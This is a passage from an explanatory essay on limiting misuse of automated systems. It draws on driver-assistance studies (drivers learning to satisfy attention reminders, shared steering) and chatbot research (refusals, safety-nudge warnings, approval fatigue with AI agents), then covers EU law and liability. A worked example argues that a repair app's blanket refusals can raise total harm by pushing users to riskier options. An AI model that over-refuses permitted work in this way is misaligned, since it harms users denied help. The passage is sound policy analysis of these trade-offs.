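A deployer can also let everyone use a system but restrict what they do with it. A limit that appears only in the instructions is weak. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Many owners whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods, while some owners of hands-free systems thought they couldn't.

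Building the limit into the product is more reliable. Ford and General Motors do this by allowing hands-free driving only under certain road conditions. This is easier for a car, which can detect what road it is on, than for a chatbot, whose deployer often has to infer a user's purpose from what they type. A user who gets a refusal can also describe the purpose differently.

A referral gives the person another source of help. If a novice asks the repair app about work inside a fuse box, it could explain the danger and offer to book an electrician. That helps only if the novice can afford one. If not, the app might prevent more harm by explaining how to make the wiring safe until they can get help.

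### When refused users go elsewhere

Attackers often have another system to move to after a ban, and so do ordinary users after a refusal. Let *h* be the harm per use on the original system, *r* the harm per use on a rival system, and *a* the harm if the person uses neither. If a share *m* of refused users move to the rival, the refusal lowers total harm when

(1 − *m*) × *a* + *m* × *r* < *h*

If the rival is more dangerous than the original system, and using neither is safer, this means *m* must be below (*h* − *a*)/(*r* − *a*).

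Suppose novices leave a dangerous fault in 10% of fuse-box jobs when they use the repair app and 15% when they use a less careful rival, while electricians leave one in 0.5%. If the app refuses these jobs and every novice who doesn't switch to the rival hires an electrician, refusing reduces harm as long as fewer than about 66% of the novices switch. But some will do the job alone, with a 20% fault rate. The table shows two possible outcomes of refusing 1,000 novices, who would have left 100 faults if the app had helped them.

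| Hire an electrician | Use the rival app | Do it alone | Total faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 100 | 68 |
| 200 | 600 | 200 | 131 |

Either way, the company would see no fuse-box faults in its own records. To learn which outcome was closer to the truth, it could refuse a random half of these requests and follow up with everyone.

Refused users may also take their safer tasks to the rival. Suppose each novice does four simple jobs for every fuse-box job, and simple jobs have a 5% fault rate on the original app and 8% on the rival. Suppose also that novices who move take all five jobs to the rival, while the rest hire an electrician for the fuse box and keep using the original app for the simple jobs. The refusal then reduces harm only if fewer than about 36% of novices move. The deployer therefore has a safety reason to refuse narrowly and remain useful for everything else.

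### Reminders that drivers learn to satisfy

Most cars with partial automation alert inattentive drivers. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. Autopilot checked their attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light, then added beeps. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

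The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles, roughly one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but around the time of a reminder they looked away from the road more and did more unrelated things. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended.

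The reminders drew drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it. About half of the warnings came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so drivers may have learned to treat them as a nuisance.

Lockouts may work better. The 14 drivers had 16 lockouts, only one of them in the fourth week, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that lockouts deter serious misuse. But one driver had 12 of the 16, and no comparison group drove without lockouts, so this is weak evidence. Still, ten of the drivers never had a lockout, which suggests that lockouts can target the worst misuse without affecting most users.

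Monitoring attention more directly should make it harder for drivers to pass the system's checks without paying attention. A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone while nudging the wheel, but not what the driver is thinking about, and it helps only if the warning comes in time. The car in the San Antonio crash had a camera tracking the driver's gaze, and he still spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking away from the road.

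Monitoring would also change who buys the cars if drivers who expect to misuse a system avoided cars that monitor them. This would reduce harm only if those drivers chose something safer instead. In the IIHS consumer survey, most drivers said they would be comfortable with a steering-wheel sensor or a camera on their hands or face, but they might feel differently after getting a warning every three miles. The Department for Transport recommends protecting drivers' data, particularly where it could raise their insurance premiums.

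### Designs that keep people involved

Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Shared steering lets the driver move the car within its lane without switching off the lane centring. When Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed owners, Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed this, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. The researchers showed each owner videos of three motorway situations, filmed from a car of the owner's make, and asked what they would do.

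IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners with and without shared steering were about equally likely to say they would have their hands on the wheel on an empty road. When the car was passing a pickup truck with a trailer, owners with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel if the truck was close but steady, and 48% less likely if it had been weaving.

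Each group included one make that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't, so that difference is unlikely to explain the result. But people had chosen their own cars, and more cautious drivers may prefer Fords and Nissans. Most owners in every group also believed their system allowed shared steering, so if the design did cause the difference, it probably worked through habit rather than conscious knowledge. The survey measured only what people said they would do. A better test would assign the two designs at random and record how people drive.

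AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, raise a similar problem. Many ask the user to approve their actions, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Clicking "approve" can then become as automatic as nudging the steering wheel. Drawing on earlier research about automation, the paper recommends interrupting people at carefully chosen points and rotating the people who supervise agents, but it does not test these recommendations.

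### Warnings for chatbot users

A chatbot's deployer could instead warn people when an answer looks doubtful. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested this with a browser extension. After each reply from ChatGPT or Claude, a model from a different company checked the exchange for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. If it found one, a small label appeared under the reply, and users could click it for an explanation.

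The study followed 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second, it showed warnings, which appeared on 44% of replies. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 people agreed the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, and the average rating of how often chatbots were correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5.

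Their behaviour changed less. People asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the hidden warnings and 10.8% of the visible ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, but requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

People also reported checking less during the second week, although only the fall in how often they sought other viewpoints was statistically significant. One possible reason is that some people found unflagged answers more trustworthy. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and someone who checks 30% of answers at random finds an average of 6 errors. A tool then flags 40 answers, including 14 of the wrong ones. If the person now checks half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the others, they find an average of 7.6 errors with fewer checks. If they check only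 a third of the flagged answers and still a tenth of the others, they find 5.3, fewer than before they had the tool.

The study had no control group, so other differences between the two weeks could have caused the changes. The researchers also paid people up to $40 for feedback on warnings, which probably made them more attentive than ordinary users.

One week is also too short to show whether people start to ignore the warnings, which seems likely if they appear on almost half of all replies. People can also forget information they read in advance. Singer and Jenness describe a study in which 15 drivers learned about the limits of adaptive cruise control and then used it ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget the limits they never experienced. A warning at the moment of danger avoids that problem, but people are more likely to keep reading it if it appears rarely and is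 usually right. After the chatbot study, 26 of the 45 participants said they checked answers more than before, so some of the benefit may last without constant warnings.

### What the law expects

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour. The intended purpose includes uses the company advertises, so a company that advertises a risky use can't easily call it misuse.

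*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A "provider" is roughly the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The Act reserves "deployer" for an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses the system in its work.

The article is less clear about how much a provider must do about misuse. One clause requires measures against the risks of intended use and doesn't mention misuse. Another requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has evaluated through design, as far as technically feasible. Where design can't remove a risk, the provider should add other controls and give people information and, where appropriate, training. The article covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce.

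These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a July 2026 change to the law postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot or coding assistant isn't high-risk merely because someone might misuse it.

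The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate foreseeable misuse and consider users' knowledge and training. But it covers only products intended for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot can fall outside it even if millions of people use it to interpret their symptoms. The General Product Safety Regulation requires other consumer products to be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use.

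UN Regulation No. 171, which applies in Europe and some other countries, requires partial driving automation systems to monitor whether drivers are engaged and to escalate warnings if they aren't. The United States has no equivalent rule. In 2024, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues described the technology there as unregulated, and federal guidance on how such systems should communicate with drivers was almost ten years old.

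### Who should pay when a user tries something unwise?

One argument for making users pay is that only they know certain things, such as how much they have had to drink. If the deployer pays instead, it will probably raise its prices, so careful customers will subsidise reckless ones. The argument for making the deployer pay is that it designs and advertises the system, can see patterns across thousands of users and can fix a problem for all of them at once, while a novice may not know there is a danger.

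Liability also changes which users a deployer wants. Suppose the repair company earns $20 per job and a dangerous fault causes $500 of damage on average.

| Type of job | Expected damage | Company's gain without liability | Company's gain if it pays for all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | $5 | $20 | $15 |
| Novice, simple job | $25 | $20 | −$5 |
| Novice, fuse-box job | $50 | $20 | −$30 |

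Without liability, the company gains as much from a novice working on a fuse box as from an experienced user, so it has no financial reason to discourage the novice unless accidents hurt its reputation. With full liability, it would accept fuse-box jobs from novices only if it could charge at least $50 or reduce the fault rate to 4%.

Refusing the novices could increase harm. The company pays for the faults that happen with its app but receives nothing for those the app prevents. If the novices would otherwise do the work alone, with a 20% fault rate, the expected damage is $100 per job. Refusing a job then saves the company $30 but adds $50 of expected damage. Strict liability could similarly lead a health chatbot's deployer to turn away people who have no doctor, even if the chatbot would help them.

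Full liability also creates moral hazard among users. They still have a strong reason to avoid injuring themselves, but less reason to protect other people. Many legal systems address part of this problem by reducing compensation for injured people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident. A new EU directive on product liability also allows this. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

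The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. For the shop owner's booking site, that is probably the coding service, which could check the site automatically before it goes live, while the owner would have to learn about security. A driver who has been drinking can avoid a crash cheaply by taking a taxi, so the driver should pay much of the cost. But if the carmaker could cheaply detect that the driver isn't watching the road, it should pay some of the cost too.

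The Department for Transport explains that, under current British law, drivers remain fully responsible while they use driver assistance, however much of the driving it does. They stop being liable for how the car drives only when it is legally self-driving. Until that point, a carmaker can add features that tempt drivers to pay less attention without changing their legal responsibility.
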